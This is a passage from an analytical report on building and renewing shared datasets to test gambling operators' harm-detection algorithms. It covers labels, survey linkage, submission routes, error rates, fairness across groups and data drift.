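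In the 2022 survey, self-exclusion identified problem gamblers with a sensitivity of 38% and a precision of 56%. An evaluator who treated self-exclusion as the truth would penalise good algorithms, because correctly flagging the 123 problem gamblers who had never excluded themselves would count as 123 false alarms.

These surveys probably make self-excluders look healthier than they were when they signed up. Respondents could have excluded themselves as early as 2019, but the PGSI covered only the past year, and exclusion may have helped in between. In *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers*, 66.4% of the sampled self-excluders scored 8 or more before excluding themselves, and 38.9% did so twelve months after regaining access. Some of the low scorers in Sweden may therefore have had serious gambling problems when they signed up. If so, self-exclusion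 is a more precise label for problem gambling than the surveys suggest, but it still misses the majority of problem gamblers, who never excluded themselves.

Operators' own records may contain too little activity to evaluate early detection when self-exclusion is the label. *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling* (Catania and Griffiths, 2021) examined 7,732 British customers of the gambling site Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. About half did so within seven days of registering, before an early-detection algorithm could have seen a full week of their data, and 19% had less than 24 hours of activity.

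Catania and Griffiths also looked at 141 customers who had told Unibet that they were addicted. These customers had spent about three times as much on average as even the highest-spending group of self-excluders. Catania and Griffiths concluded that self-exclusion is not a reliable stand-in for problem gambling, and cited a study in which 26.3% of self-excluders had excluded themselves out of annoyance with the operator. But somebody who opens an account and closes it an hour later could also be a person with an addiction who relapsed and then changed their mind. Their history would be on other sites, as Catania and Griffiths acknowledge, so a record of little activity at Unibet does not show that a customer had no gambling problem.

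Ghaharian and colleagues suggest counting only self-excluders who have a long enough record with the operator. That would remove newcomers who self-excluded out of annoyance, but also people who relapsed and people who developed gambling problems quickly.

### Survey scores and thresholds

Survey scores are the better label, but only six of the 58 publications that Delfabbro and colleagues reviewed included an independent survey measure of problem gambling. The first difficulty is choosing a cut-off. The early-detection example uses 5 and Auer and Griffiths used 8, while *A scoping review of routinely collected linked data* found four studies that used 1 and two that used 3. In the Swedish survey of 2022, 13% of respondents scored 8 or more, 26% scored 3 or more and 44% scored 1 or more, so the choice of cut-off can more than triple the number of people an algorithm is supposed to find.

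A dataset can avoid this problem by storing the answers to all nine questions instead of a single flag. Evaluators could then choose their own cut-off or give some answers more weight. For example, Auer and Griffiths picked out the 79 of their 248 problem gamblers who had answered "almost always" to at least one of three questions, about feeling they had a problem, damage to their health and damage to their finances. According to the scoping review, the PGSI was not designed to measure harm, and studies that rely on it may miss people with milder harm.

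Careless answers are another difficulty. Of the 1,287 players in Auer and Griffiths's sample, 60 had the maximum score of 27, but only eight had a score of 26. The casino had recorded how long each player took, and Auer and Griffiths removed the fastest respondents, who made up more than a quarter of the sample. Of the remaining 945 players, eleven had a score of 27. A benchmark should include response times so that evaluators can decide for themselves whom to remove.

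Customers may also give guarded answers, particularly if the operator asks the questions. Someone who has borrowed money to gamble might reasonably worry that the operator will close their account if they admit it.

Evaluators can use behavioural thresholds instead of surveys to label gamblers as at risk. They might count anybody who chases losses or suddenly gambles far more than usual. But they work out these labels from records the detection algorithm already has. If the label is "three deposits within twelve hours", an algorithm can score perfectly by counting deposits, and its score does not show whether those people were suffering.

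Thresholds also tend to agree poorly with what gamblers report. One team that Auer and Griffiths cite derived limits for low-risk gambling from a survey and betting records, including staking no more than about €168 a month and losing no more than about €26. Its predictions scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Two studies by Auer and Griffiths show how much the choice of label can matter. In one, which labelled players by PGSI score, problem gamblers ended 78% of their sessions with less than €5 in the account, compared with 65% for other players. According to Delfabbro and colleagues, the other used risk ratings from Mentor, a system that Auer developed, and found that lower-risk players emptied their accounts more often. The studies covered different players, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, an algorithm that treated an empty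 account as a warning sign would appear to work on the first dataset and fail on the second.

Ghaharian and colleagues propose a set of benchmarks instead of a single label. The benchmarks can change as the definition of "at-risk" becomes clearer, but each label must come from clear steps that others can repeat. They rule out labels that rest on unexplained human judgement, which would exclude ratings by an expert panel like the one behind Mindway AI's 87%, unless the panel published a repeatable procedure. A sensible compromise would be to use survey scores as the main label and self-exclusions as a second one, since self-exclusions cost almost nothing to collect and cover every customer.

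### Linking surveys to accounts

A mandate that covers only existing records yields no PGSI scores, so it would have to require surveys as well. That could work in four steps:

1. The research body that holds the data draws a random sample from each operator's list of customer codes.
2. The operator, which knows the names behind the codes, sends each person an invitation with a personal link.
3. Customers who agree to take part answer on the research body's website, where the operator cannot see their answers.
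4. The research body uses the code to join the answers to the account records.

A random sample would be less biased than data like Auer and Griffiths's, which came only from players who sought out the questionnaire. The research body could also compare the account records of people who replied with those of people who didn't, and correct for any differences.

Most of the expense comes from low response rates. PwC's survey for GambleAware received answers from about 6% of the customers it contacted, and Patterns of Play linked accounts for about 11%. At those rates, an operator would have to invite between 51,000 and 87,000 new customers to fill the specimen dataset of 5,465. By the sixth month, many of them would have stopped playing and some would have excluded themselves, but the survey would still have to reach them because they are probably more likely than average to have been harmed.

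General population surveys are no substitute because they include too few high scorers from any one operator. The Gambling Commission surveyed 20,775 British adults over a year, and 2.4% of adults scored 8 or more in 2025. That is roughly 500 people, spread across the country's operators and betting shops, and many of them may not gamble online.

### A common data dictionary

Operators record the same events in different ways. Ghaharian and colleagues mention that one operator may call a "stake" what another calls an "amount", and that a "bonus stake" can also be called a "free stake". Some operators record a winning bet as a positive number and others as a negative one. Some record a bet that combines several outcomes as one bet, and others list each part separately.

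A person can match up the names in an afternoon, but a wrong sign is more dangerous because the file still looks normal. If an evaluator merges two operators' files without reversing one of them, one operator's heavy losers will appear to be big winners. Signs can be confusing even in published research. In Auer and Griffiths's tables, an "average monetary loss" of –€68.24 means the players lost money, and one of €4.22 means they won.

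Datasets differ in how they define variables as well as in what they call them. Auer and Griffiths counted two bets as part of the same session if the player placed them within 15 minutes of each other. An operator that counted from login to logout would get fewer, longer sessions from the same bets, and every marker measured per session would change. If the dataset holds time-stamped bets, evaluators can apply one definition to all the data.

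A data dictionary fixes the name, unit, sign and meaning of each field in advance. It also has to explain what a blank means. Australian players can cancel a withdrawal and gamble the money instead, which researchers regard as a warning sign, but Great Britain has banned the practice. The absence of cancelled withdrawals is therefore informative about an Australian player but not a British one. A regulator can write the dictionary into licence conditions before operators build their systems, as Mark Gottlieb of the Public Health Advocacy Institute wishes Massachusetts had done. Existing operators would have to pay once to convert their records, and the work would probably get easier afterwards.

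### Documentation

Each dataset also needs a description of where it came from. Ghaharian and colleagues want this to include the dataset's size, an owner who can answer questions, a version number and every processing step. They consider the timing of the label relative to the play critical. They also suggest publishing a peer-reviewed paper with each dataset, because existing repositories mostly store data without checking its quality.

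Auer and Griffiths's sample could mislead someone who had no description of how it was selected. Twenty-six per cent of the 945 players scored 8 or more on the PGSI, so someone who received only the file might conclude that a quarter of the casino's customers were problem gamblers. The paper explains that the players had found the questionnaire themselves and that the researchers had removed the fastest respondents, so the figure is weak evidence about the casino's customers as a whole.

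Writing all this down is dull and earns academics little credit. Ghaharian and colleagues suggest giving each dataset a permanent identifier so that other researchers can cite it like a paper.

### What the operator did, and what happened elsewhere

The dataset should also include each operator's risk scores, their dates, and what happened after each score, such as a call or a closed account. American lenders must similarly report what their underwriting software recommended.

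The data must record interventions, because a successful one can make a correct flag look wrong. Suppose that an algorithm flags a new customer on day five, a member of staff calls, and the customer cuts down and scores 1 on the PGSI six months later. The flag would count as a false alarm. If the algorithm worked perfectly and staff always persuaded the people it flagged to stop, its measured precision would be zero. Knowing who received a call lets the evaluator analyse those customers separately. This does not fully solve the problem, because nobody can know what would have happened without the call, but it keeps the evaluator from counting successful interventions as false alarms.

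Operators will resist handing over the scores. The agenda for the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's meeting of 6 November 2025 listed a closed session on how operators used technology, on the ground that disclosure would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A research body could accept the scores without the code behind them, so that operators reveal less about how their systems work.

An operator's records also lack the customer's gambling elsewhere, which the PGSI covers too. If the dataset gives each person a single code across all operators, an evaluator can separate cases the algorithm missed despite evidence in the operator's records from cases no algorithm could have found from those records alone. Operators would need to share information to find the second kind.

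Linkage works only for companies that the mandate covers. In the 2022 Swedish survey, 49% of self-excluders said they had gambled while excluded, and Håkansson and Komzia identify overseas sites outside the national register as a particular problem. Those sites would also not supply data to a Swedish benchmark.

### What section 97 would allow

Section 97, the Massachusetts law on casino player data, lists fields that the state must keep. They cover some of what an evaluator needs.

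| What an evaluator needs | Does section 97 list it? |
| --- | --- |
| Amounts staked, speed and length of play | yes |
| Age, gender and region | yes |
| Features of the game | yes, without its name or maker |
| Clock times of sessions | no, only frequency and length |
| Wins and losses | no |
| Deposits and withdrawals | no |
| Limits, breaks and self-exclusions | no |
| Survey answers | no |
| Operator's risk scores and interventions | no |
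| One code per person across casinos | no, though the commission asked suppliers for it |

The commission can add to this list. The list already includes age, gender and information about how a game works, all of which the specimen dataset lacks. Evaluators could use age and gender to check whether an algorithm flags some groups much more often than others.

The game features partly make up for the missing loss data. Auer and Griffiths estimate losses by multiplying the stake by the house edge, the share of stakes that the casino keeps in the long run. If the €489.60 in the sample record went into a slot machine that returns 95%, the expected loss would be €24.48, although the player actually lost €74.20. The estimate is decent over many sessions but doesn't help identify someone trying to win back losses from one bad night. Critics quoted by Delfabbro and colleagues add that it works less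 well for games like blackjack, where poor players lose more than the house edge implies.

With only the listed fields, researchers could run a published set of rules on casino players and count how many it flags. They could also run two algorithms on the same players and measure how often the two agree. Frequent disagreement would prove that at least one was wrong, but not which. Without labels, researchers could not calculate sensitivity or precision.

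If the commission matched the state's self-exclusion list to the playing records, researchers could run a rough version of the test for highly engaged players, with all the weaknesses of self-exclusion as a label. The early-detection test would still require a registration date and a later survey. Section 97 covers only casinos, so it cannot provide the lottery or universal datasets.

Some of the missing fields should be easy to add. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2019) published an evaluation of PlayMyWay, a budgeting tool for slots players. The evaluation used data on the types and sizes of budgets that players set and on how they responded to notifications, so at least one casino's system has already recorded how customers use a safety tool.

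## How would an operator's algorithm be tested on the data?

The proposed benchmark was still a framework when members of Ghaharian's team presented it at a UNLV conference in May 2026. A test would probably resemble a machine-learning competition. The evaluator would release some labelled player records so that companies could adjust their software, withhold others, and compare each algorithm's flags on the withheld records with their labels.

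### Four ways to submit an algorithm

Ghaharian and colleagues describe four routes by which a company could submit its results.

| Route | What the evaluator learns | How a company could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published paper | the method as its makers describe it, after peer review | try many models and publish only the best |
| Full code and model | how the algorithm works, and whether the results can be reproduced | submit a better version than the one it uses on customers |
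| Predictions only | which test players the company says its algorithm flagged | have staff or other software choose the flags |
| Sealed program that the evaluator runs | which test players the software really flags | build in answers for players it can recognise, or submit a better version |

They suggest badges to show how thoroughly a result has been checked: bronze for predictions alone, silver for a sealed program, and gold for full code plus a published paper. Full code reveals the most, but few vendors will want to hand over their main asset. A sealed program keeps the code private but requires more engineering work from the evaluator. Papers are slow, have no common format, and have a poor record in this field. Marionneau and colleagues found that studies often used unsuitable performance measures and that industry funding or involvement was common.

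Whichever route a company takes, the test labels have to stay secret. If anyone can download them, a company can adjust its model until it fits the test players, and neither the code nor a paper would necessarily reveal this. Even hidden labels can leak through the scores. If a company submits predictions that flag a single player and gets back a sensitivity above zero, it knows that this player is at risk, and it can repeat this for each player. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions, rounding the scores and keeping a final set of players on which each company may test its model only once.

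A gambling operator may recognise its own customers in the test data, a problem that digit recognition does not have. Even if the dataset replaces names with codes, the exact times and sizes of someone's bets will match the operator's records. If the label is self-exclusion, the operator already knows which of its customers self-excluded, so survey scores it has never seen are safer labels.

None of the four routes proves that the submitted algorithm is the one the operator uses. A company could submit a sensitive version and run a less sensitive one that annoys fewer customers. A mandate that covered operators' past risk scores would solve this. An evaluator could compare those scores with the survey labels without receiving any software, and the operator could not improve the scores afterwards. But each operator's scores would cover only its own customers, so this would work better for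 auditing one company than for ranking several.

### A public algorithm from the Netherlands

There is now one example of full disclosure. The University of Amsterdam's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* (2026) announced a free algorithm that uses online casino players' gambling behaviour to estimate their risk. The Dutch regulator, the Ksa, published the algorithm on its website on 18 August 2026. PhD candidate Charles de Leau developed it with two professors, and the regulator's addiction prevention fund paid for the work.

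The training data included every bet by every player at 13 Dutch online casinos from 30 July 2023 to 30 July 2025. De Leau got the data through a provision in Dutch law that requires casinos to make user data available for independent research, according to the announcement carried by AlphaGalileo, a research news service. He is the only person who has used the provision so far. This is strong evidence that a legal duty can produce much better data than voluntary sharing, which gave Patterns of Play only 15-minute totals for slots and casino games.

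The Ksa can now run the model on an operator's customers and compare the results with the operator's own risk scores. Large disagreements would give it a reason to question the operator. The announcement gives no sensitivity or precision for the new model, so its scores can't be assumed to be correct. If operators adopted the public model, their scores would match the regulator's and the comparison would be useless.

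### A worked audit

Suppose an evaluator tests two algorithms on 10,000 players, of whom 1,000 are at risk. Algorithm A has a high threshold and flags only clear cases, while algorithm B has a low threshold. A's error rates are close to those that *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) reports for a Playtech model at a bingo-focused operator, where the label was self-exclusion, and B's are invented. Specificity is the share of players not at risk whom the algorithm does not flag.

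| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 97% | 80% |
| At-risk players flagged | 500 | 800 |
| At-risk players missed | 500 | 200 |
| Other players wrongly flagged | 270 | 1,800 |
| Precision | 500 of 770 (65%) | 800 of 2,600 (31%) |

B finds 300 more people in trouble but also flags 1,530 more who are not, or about five extra false alarms for each extra person found. B is the better choice if reaching one at-risk player is worth bothering about five others.

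If a flag triggers a message suggesting a deposit limit, B seems better, because the five can ignore the message. If a flag closes the account, A looks better, because five people lose access to a legal product for every additional person protected. A is also better when staff can't call everyone flagged. Suppose they can make only 770 calls. With A, they would reach all 500 of the at-risk players it flagged. With 770 names picked at random from B's list, they would reach about 237 at-risk players.

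*Perceptions of AI-Based Interventions Among Online Gamblers*, a poster by Raja, Kim and colleagues, offers some evidence of how sure gamblers think an operator should be before it intervenes. The researchers asked 362 online gamblers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to rate 20 interventions in short scenarios that varied the operator's certainty that the customer had a problem. Respondents supported limit-setting at about 25% certainty, but self-exclusion or personal outreach only when certainty approached 90%. Their answers did not differ significantly according to whether an employee or an AI had made the judgement, or whether the intervention was compulsory.

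Precision is roughly the average certainty behind a flag, so both algorithms would be precise enough to justify setting limits, but neither would justify an exclusion. On this view, an operator should use B to suggest limits and set a threshold well above A's before it excludes anyone. The judgements were about imaginary customers, and people may feel differently when they receive the message themselves.

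At the worldwide prevalence of 1.4%, A's precision would fall to about 19% and B's to about 5%, so neither would reach even the 25% that respondents wanted for limits. Heirene and Newall (2026) discuss the same trade-off for Britain's financial risk assessments. They argue that the spending threshold that triggers an assessment should be set so that most at-risk gamblers spend more than it and most other gamblers spend less.

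A and B could be the same software with different settings. To compare the software itself, an evaluator should collect risk scores instead of yes-or-no flags and set the thresholds so that both algorithms flag the same number of players. The one that finds more at-risk players then has both higher sensitivity and higher precision. Researchers often report AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that an algorithm gives a randomly chosen at-risk player a higher score than a randomly chosen player who is not at risk, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC is convenient, but it includes thresholds that no operator would use.

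### How many labelled players does a test need?

Sensitivity is calculated only from the at-risk players in the sample. With *n* at-risk players and a measured sensitivity *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 100 at-risk players and about 3.5 with 500.

Suppose two products score 80% and 87%. With 100 at-risk players, the first product's true score could be between 72% and 88%, so the difference could easily be luck. With 500 players, the two ranges are roughly 76.5–83.5% and 84–90%, and the second product is almost certainly better.

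The evaluator would need about 440 at-risk players per product to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size if it tested the products on different people. A common dataset would also let it test both products on the same people, which requires a smaller sample because much of the chance variation in who is sampled affects both equally. If the products disagreed about only 15% of the at-risk players, about 240 would be enough.

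Many more people have to answer a survey, because most of them will not be at risk. The table uses the worldwide prevalence and the 16% for online casino and slots players. The last two columns show how many answers the evaluator would need for the same margin in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the players, such as those under 25, if its members were as likely as everyone else to be at risk.

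| At-risk players needed | Margin at 80% sensitivity | Surveys at 1.4% | Surveys at 16% | For a one-fifth subgroup at 1.4% | For a one-fifth subgroup at 16% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 points | 7,143 | 625 | 35,714 | 3,125 |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 35,714 | 3,125 | 178,571 | 15,625 |

These figures are for completed surveys. If about 11% of customers responded, as in Patterns of Play, 3,125 answers would take about 28,000 invitations, and 35,714 would take about 325,000. A regulator could send 28,000 invitations to online casino customers by drawing on several operators. Sending 325,000 would be very hard, but the proposed lottery dataset might need about that many if lottery players are closer to the worldwide figure.

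Existing research samples are mostly too small for this test. *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) analysed 1,611 online gamblers. If 16% of them were at risk, the sample would include about 258 at-risk players, giving a margin of error of 5 points. A subgroup one-fifth that size would include about 52, giving a margin of 11 points.

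An evaluator could cut the cost in two ways. It could oversample heavy spenders, as Patterns of Play did with frequent gamblers, but it would still have to survey some light spenders to count the at-risk players among them. It could also recruit people already known to have gambling problems, like the 506 diagnosed gamblers in the Spanish project. That many people is enough to measure sensitivity to within about 3.5 percentage points, at least for cases as serious as theirs, but measuring precision also requires a representative sample of ordinary customers.

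### Does the algorithm work equally well for everyone?

An algorithm with a good overall score can still miss many more people in one group than in another. Percy and colleagues, who worked for Playtech, checked for this by gender at two operators and decided in advance to accept differences of up to 2 points. At a slots-focused operator, the model detected 67.0% of self-excluded women and 65.3% of self-excluded men. At the bingo operator, it detected 53.7% of the women and 46.5% of the men. They had started from a concern in earlier research that gambling data mostly capture male patterns, but only 10.4% of the players in the bingo data were recorded as men.

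The first fix, adding gender to the model, narrowed the gap only by making detection worse for women. The second used separate models trained on men, on women and on players who had not stated their gender, and gave each player the highest of the three risk ratings. This cut the gap from 7.2 to 4.0 points with a small loss of overall accuracy.

If men made up the same share of all 18,275 bingo players, only about 355 of them had self-excluded. The margin of error on the 7.2-point gap is then about 6 points. The gap is probably real, but the remaining 4 points could be chance. A dataset of more than 18,000 people can therefore be too small to test fairness well.

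In *Comparing 'fair' machine learning models for detecting at-risk online gamblers*, Murch, Kairouz and French (2025) rejected fairness through unawareness, which means leaving age and sex out of the model, because they found that both were significantly linked to gambling problems. They used samples of 9,145 and 10,716 players from a Canadian gambling site owned by a province. They also built models on two other definitions of fairness. Classification parity requires the same error rates in every group, and outcome calibration requires a given score to signal the same risk in every group. Neither model was better on every measure.

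The two ideas conflict whenever groups differ in how common gambling problems are. Imagine 1,000 younger players, 150 of them at risk, and 1,000 older players, 50 of them at risk. An algorithm with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both groups satisfies parity. Among younger players it flags 120 correctly and 170 wrongly, so 41% of its flags are right. Among older players it flags 40 correctly and 190 wrongly, so only 17% are right. An evaluator could raise the threshold for older players to make more of their flags correct, but the algorithm would then miss more of those at risk. The evaluator should publish sensitivity and precision for each group and leave the choice between them to the regulator.

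Evaluators can do this only if the dataset includes age and gender, even when the model doesn't use gender. Percy and colleagues report that companies had removed gender from live models out of caution about European data protection law.

### What gamblers say they would accept

In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether 36 imaginary detection tools worked well, were fair and were good enough for real use. Bar charts showed how often each tool missed people with gambling problems and how often it wrongly flagged others, separately for older and younger players.

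When judging how well a tool worked, participants cared more about sensitivity than specificity. They also gave lower ratings on all three questions to tools that made more mistakes with one age group, whichever group it was. Participants' own gambling problems made no significant difference to their ratings. Murch and colleagues concluded that a tool ready for real use should have a sensitivity of about 74%, a specificity of about 69% and similar results across ages. Most published models they checked fell short of the sensitivity and specificity figures, and few studies had tested fairness.

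The standard is a useful first attempt, but regulators shouldn't copy it into a rule. The two percentages are averages over the 132 ratings, out of 3,792, for which a statistical model predicted clear approval. Those ratings came from 22 of the 107 participants, so the figures describe what the most easily satisfied fifth of the sample liked. They are also averages, not minimums, so some of the tools behind them scored lower.

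The charts also didn't show how common gambling problems are. Among the 10,000 players in the worked audit, a tool that just met the standard would find 740 at-risk players and wrongly flag 2,790 others, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong. Participants might have been less tolerant if they had seen those numbers, and Murch and colleagues suggest that presenting the information differently could change the answers.

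### What a good score leaves open

An algorithm can score too low on a benchmark if the dataset lacks information it needs. Heirene (2026) tested models on customers of online sports and race betting sites. With account data alone, the models reached an AUROC of 0.74–0.75, and 30 days of records worked about as well as six months. Adding survey answers raised the AUROC to 0.76–0.85, mainly because of two questions about how many gambling accounts customers held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. Software that asks customers those questions would lose that advantage if tested on a dataset of only bets and deposits.

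The evaluator could let the vendor retrain its software on the available fields, but the result would then measure the vendor's method and not the product that operators buy. The product as sold may be hard to test because it may rely on features that exist only in some countries. Evaluators could report both results next to the score of a simple published model, a baseline that Ghaharian and colleagues propose supplying with every task. Operators have little reason to pay for a commercial system that can't beat a basic statistical model anyone can run.

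A high score also does not show that customers are better off. Suppose the operator using A phones everyone A flags and persuades one in ten of the at-risk customers to cut down, while the operator using B emails everyone B flags and persuades one in fifty. A would help 50 people and B only 16, although B has the higher sensitivity.

Researchers need a randomised trial to measure the effect of an intervention, and *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* reports one with online gamblers. An operator could randomly choose which flagged customers get a phone call and which get the usual email, and a research body could survey both groups six months later. Everyone in the trial would then get some kind of help. A duty to hand over records would not be enough to produce such a trial, because the operator would have to change how it treats customers.

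## How often does the dataset have to be renewed?

A benchmark built from gambling records becomes less reliable over time. Gambling changes, so an algorithm that does well on old records may do badly on current customers. Companies' scores also rise, without their software finding more people in trouble, when they submit one version after another or train on records that have become public.

Regulators, local economies and new products keep changing how people gamble, and researchers call the result data drift. Ghaharian and colleagues therefore argue that a gambling benchmark "cannot be static". They contrast it with a collection of handwritten digits, which needs hardly any updating because handwriting changes so little. They do not say how often a gambling benchmark should be updated.

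### How fast do detection models age?

Researchers often mention drift but rarely measure it. Ajhari and colleagues list drift among the recurrent limitations of the studies they reviewed. In the first long-term test, a team in Quebec ran detection models on customers of the same gambling site 30 months apart.

Murch, Kairouz and French (2023), in *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, report that the sensitivity and specificity of two models changed significantly between September 2019 and February 2022, possibly because the inputs and the scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) had drifted. One model identified users of the province's gambling website who scored 5 or more on the PGSI, and the other identified those who scored 8 or more. Each used ten inputs drawn from deposits, betting and account details. The researchers had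 data from 9,145 users in 2019 and 11,258 in 2022, who filled in the PGSI and shared their previous 12 months of records. After the researchers set new thresholds for flagging users, both measures returned to their earlier levels.

*Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* (Murch and Kairouz, 2023) gives figures for people who scored 8 or more. Sensitivity was 81.94% in 2019 and 81.88% in 2022, and specificity was 72.20% and 73.94%. The figures for the two years are so close that they probably describe the model with its new threshold.

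A model can still rank players in a sensible order after its threshold has become outdated. If prices rise and everyone deposits 10% more, risk scores may go up across the board, and the old threshold will flag too many people. Raising the threshold solves the problem, but an operator needs new PGSI answers to know how far to raise it. So even this reassuring result is a reason to collect new labels at least every 30 months.

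The Quebec evidence covers one provincially operated site at two dates, so it can't show when the thresholds began to go out of date. It may also make the models look better than they are. Auer and Griffiths, with Niklas Hopfgartner and Denis Helic, point out that anyone who had placed a single bet in 12 months could be in the 2019 sample, and that the many inactive players may explain the high scores. Telling a daily gambler from someone who bought one lottery ticket is easy in any year. A model could stay good at that while getting worse at identifying regular players in trouble.

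A newer Swedish study measured how much predictions depend on recent training records, not how often a dataset has to be renewed. In *Insights into the temporal dynamics of identifying problem gambling*, which the operator LeoVegas funded, Andersson, Carlbring and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of 35,048 online gamblers from January 2019 onwards and tested them on the final year, which ended in July 2023. They call the predictions stable over time, meaning that removing the last 30, 60 or 90 days of each player's training records made little difference. With 90 days removed, the model flagged nearly everybody (98% of the higher-risk players and 96% of the low-risk ones).

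All versions had an AUROC of only about 0.61. The published scores cover only the final year, so readers can't tell whether the model got worse over time or was weak from the start. The labels came from assessments of customers of concern by the operator's staff, and a logging error left most of those assessments near the beginning of the period. If staff habits change between versions of a dataset, an evaluator could mistake this for a change in the players, so a renewed dataset needs the same labelling procedure every year.

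### New brands and new countries

Comparisons between brands and countries offer indirect evidence on how datasets age. An operator that adds a casino to its sportsbook applies its old model to a new kind of play, much as it would if its customers' habits had changed.

In *Evaluating the generalizability of payment behavioral profiles across gambling brands* (2024), Ghaharian, Abarbanel and colleagues sorted 2,286 customers of a casino-focused brand into five groups by their deposits and withdrawals. They then grouped 5,580 customers of a sports-focused brand in two ways, once from scratch with the same method and once by assigning them to the casino brand's groups, and checked whether the same people ended up together. The two large low-risk groups matched, but the three smaller groups at potential risk matched only partly.

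*Payment Profiles* (Ghaharian, 2022), an earlier dissertation on the same data, reports that the low-risk groups contained 88% of the casino customers. The other three groups contained about 8%, 2% and 1%, or roughly 180, 50 and 20 people. Groups that small are unstable for statistical reasons alone, so the result doesn't prove that risky players behave differently at the two brands. The profiles did carry over well for the customers an operator has least reason to worry about. The groups had no labels of harm, so "potential risk" is an interpretation of payment patterns.

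The study by Hopfgartner, Auer, Helic and Griffiths (2024) did have labels. It used 1,743 online casino players who had completed the PGSI between January 2022 and November 2023: 1,285 in Britain, 353 in Spain and 105 in Canada. The researchers trained five types of model on players from two countries and tested them on the third. They then trained the same types on players from all three countries, holding back 30% of the players for testing. The table gives the AUROC of the best model in each case.

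| Country tested | Trained on the other two countries | Trained on all three | Total deposits alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Great Britain | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Spain | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Models built abroad performed better than chance, and local data improved performance by about 0.05. Part of the British gain may come from having more training data, because the models had only 458 people to learn from without British players, against about 1,220 in the mixed version. The Canadian figures are also uncertain because they rest on about 32 people (30% of 105), of whom perhaps 11 had gambling problems. One type of model did much worse on Canadians after training on some of them, which is probably noise.

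An earlier study, *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar conclusion with self-exclusion as the label. Its models performed reasonably well on other operators and countries.

The 2024 study also found that including amounts of money did not improve the model once it had variables such as deposits per session and how often players emptied their accounts. The researchers argue that counts of behaviour transfer better between countries because they depend less on income. These counts should also stay useful for longer, since inflation affects how much people deposit more directly than how often. An evaluator could test this by tracking which algorithms' performance falls least from one version of the dataset to the next.

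### When a rule or a shock changes the data overnight

Drift may be slow enough to ignore for a year or two, but a ban changes the data immediately. Britain's ban on cancelling withdrawals, for example, removed a warning sign that models in Australia can still use.

Suppose a model adds up risk points and flags anyone who reaches 8. A customer has 5 points for repeated deposits and 3 for cancelled withdrawals. If cancelling withdrawals is then banned, the same customer with the same problem scores only 5, and the operator never contacts them. The model would still perform as well as before on a test dataset from before the ban, because that dataset contains a signal that current customers can no longer produce.

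The evaluator could quickly estimate how much the ban worsens the model's performance by deleting cancelled withdrawals from the old records and running the model again. That estimate would leave out how players respond to the ban. Someone who would have cancelled a withdrawal may make a new deposit instead, and the model might flag them because of that deposit. Measuring the effect of these responses requires records from after the ban.

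Shocks can also come from outside gambling. *Transitioning Between Online Gambling Modalities and Decrease in Total Gambling Activity*, a study of Sweden in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, found that players moved between types of online gambling while total activity fell, with no sign that problematic gambling became more intense. The 30 months between the Quebec samples included the pandemic, and the Quebec models needed only new thresholds, so a shock does not always make a model unusable.

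### How companies wear out a test

Secret labels and a limit on submissions slow the second kind of decay but don't stop it. A company might submit twenty variants of its algorithm, each with a true sensitivity of 80% and the same false-alarm rate. With 500 at-risk players in the test, chance typically moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 83%, or about 87% with only 100 at-risk players. The company can then advertise a score that its software would not reach on other players. Real variants resemble each other, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a company can also keep trying for years.

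The lucky variant loses its advantage on a fresh sample of players. Its score falls back to about 80%, and the evaluator can see from the drop how much of the earlier score was luck.

### A yearly cycle

The evidence on drift does not point to an exact interval. A year is sensible, partly because the PGSI asks about the past 12 months, which in a January survey would be the year of play that has just ended. Quarterly surveys would ask about overlapping periods and tire respondents.

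| When | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| January–December 2027 | customers play, and operators record it in the standard format |
| January–February 2028 | the research body surveys a random sample |
| By 31 March 2028 | operators deliver the 2027 records |
| May 2028 | version 2027.1 opens as the hidden test, and developers receive most of the 2026 labels for training |
| May 2029 | version 2028.1 replaces it, and developers receive most of the 2027 labels |

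American mortgage lenders already file on a similar calendar. The early-detection test would need its own timetable.

Each year's player data would thus serve as a secret test set for twelve months and then become training data. The evaluator should permanently withhold part of each version, because an algorithm trained on the 2027 players would get an inflated score on them. If the 2027 version included 500 at-risk players and the evaluator withheld a fifth of them, later algorithms could still be tested on 100 unseen players from that year, although the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Withholding more would make that test more precise but leave developers less data to train on.

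The version number matters most when somebody finds an error. If an operator reversed the signs on its wins and losses, for example, the corrected file becomes 2027.2, and the evaluator has to rerun every algorithm before comparing old scores with new ones. Companies should have to quote the version with the score, as in "80% sensitivity on 2027.1".

Between yearly versions, operators could send small samples without survey answers. Given Heirene's results with 30-day records, one month of data each quarter might be enough to run the algorithms. If the share of customers that an algorithm flags jumped from 8% to 12%, for example, it would be unclear without survey answers whether more people were in trouble or the algorithm had become less accurate. A jump like that, or a ban on a feature, would justify an extra survey before the next January.

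### Scoring an old algorithm on new players

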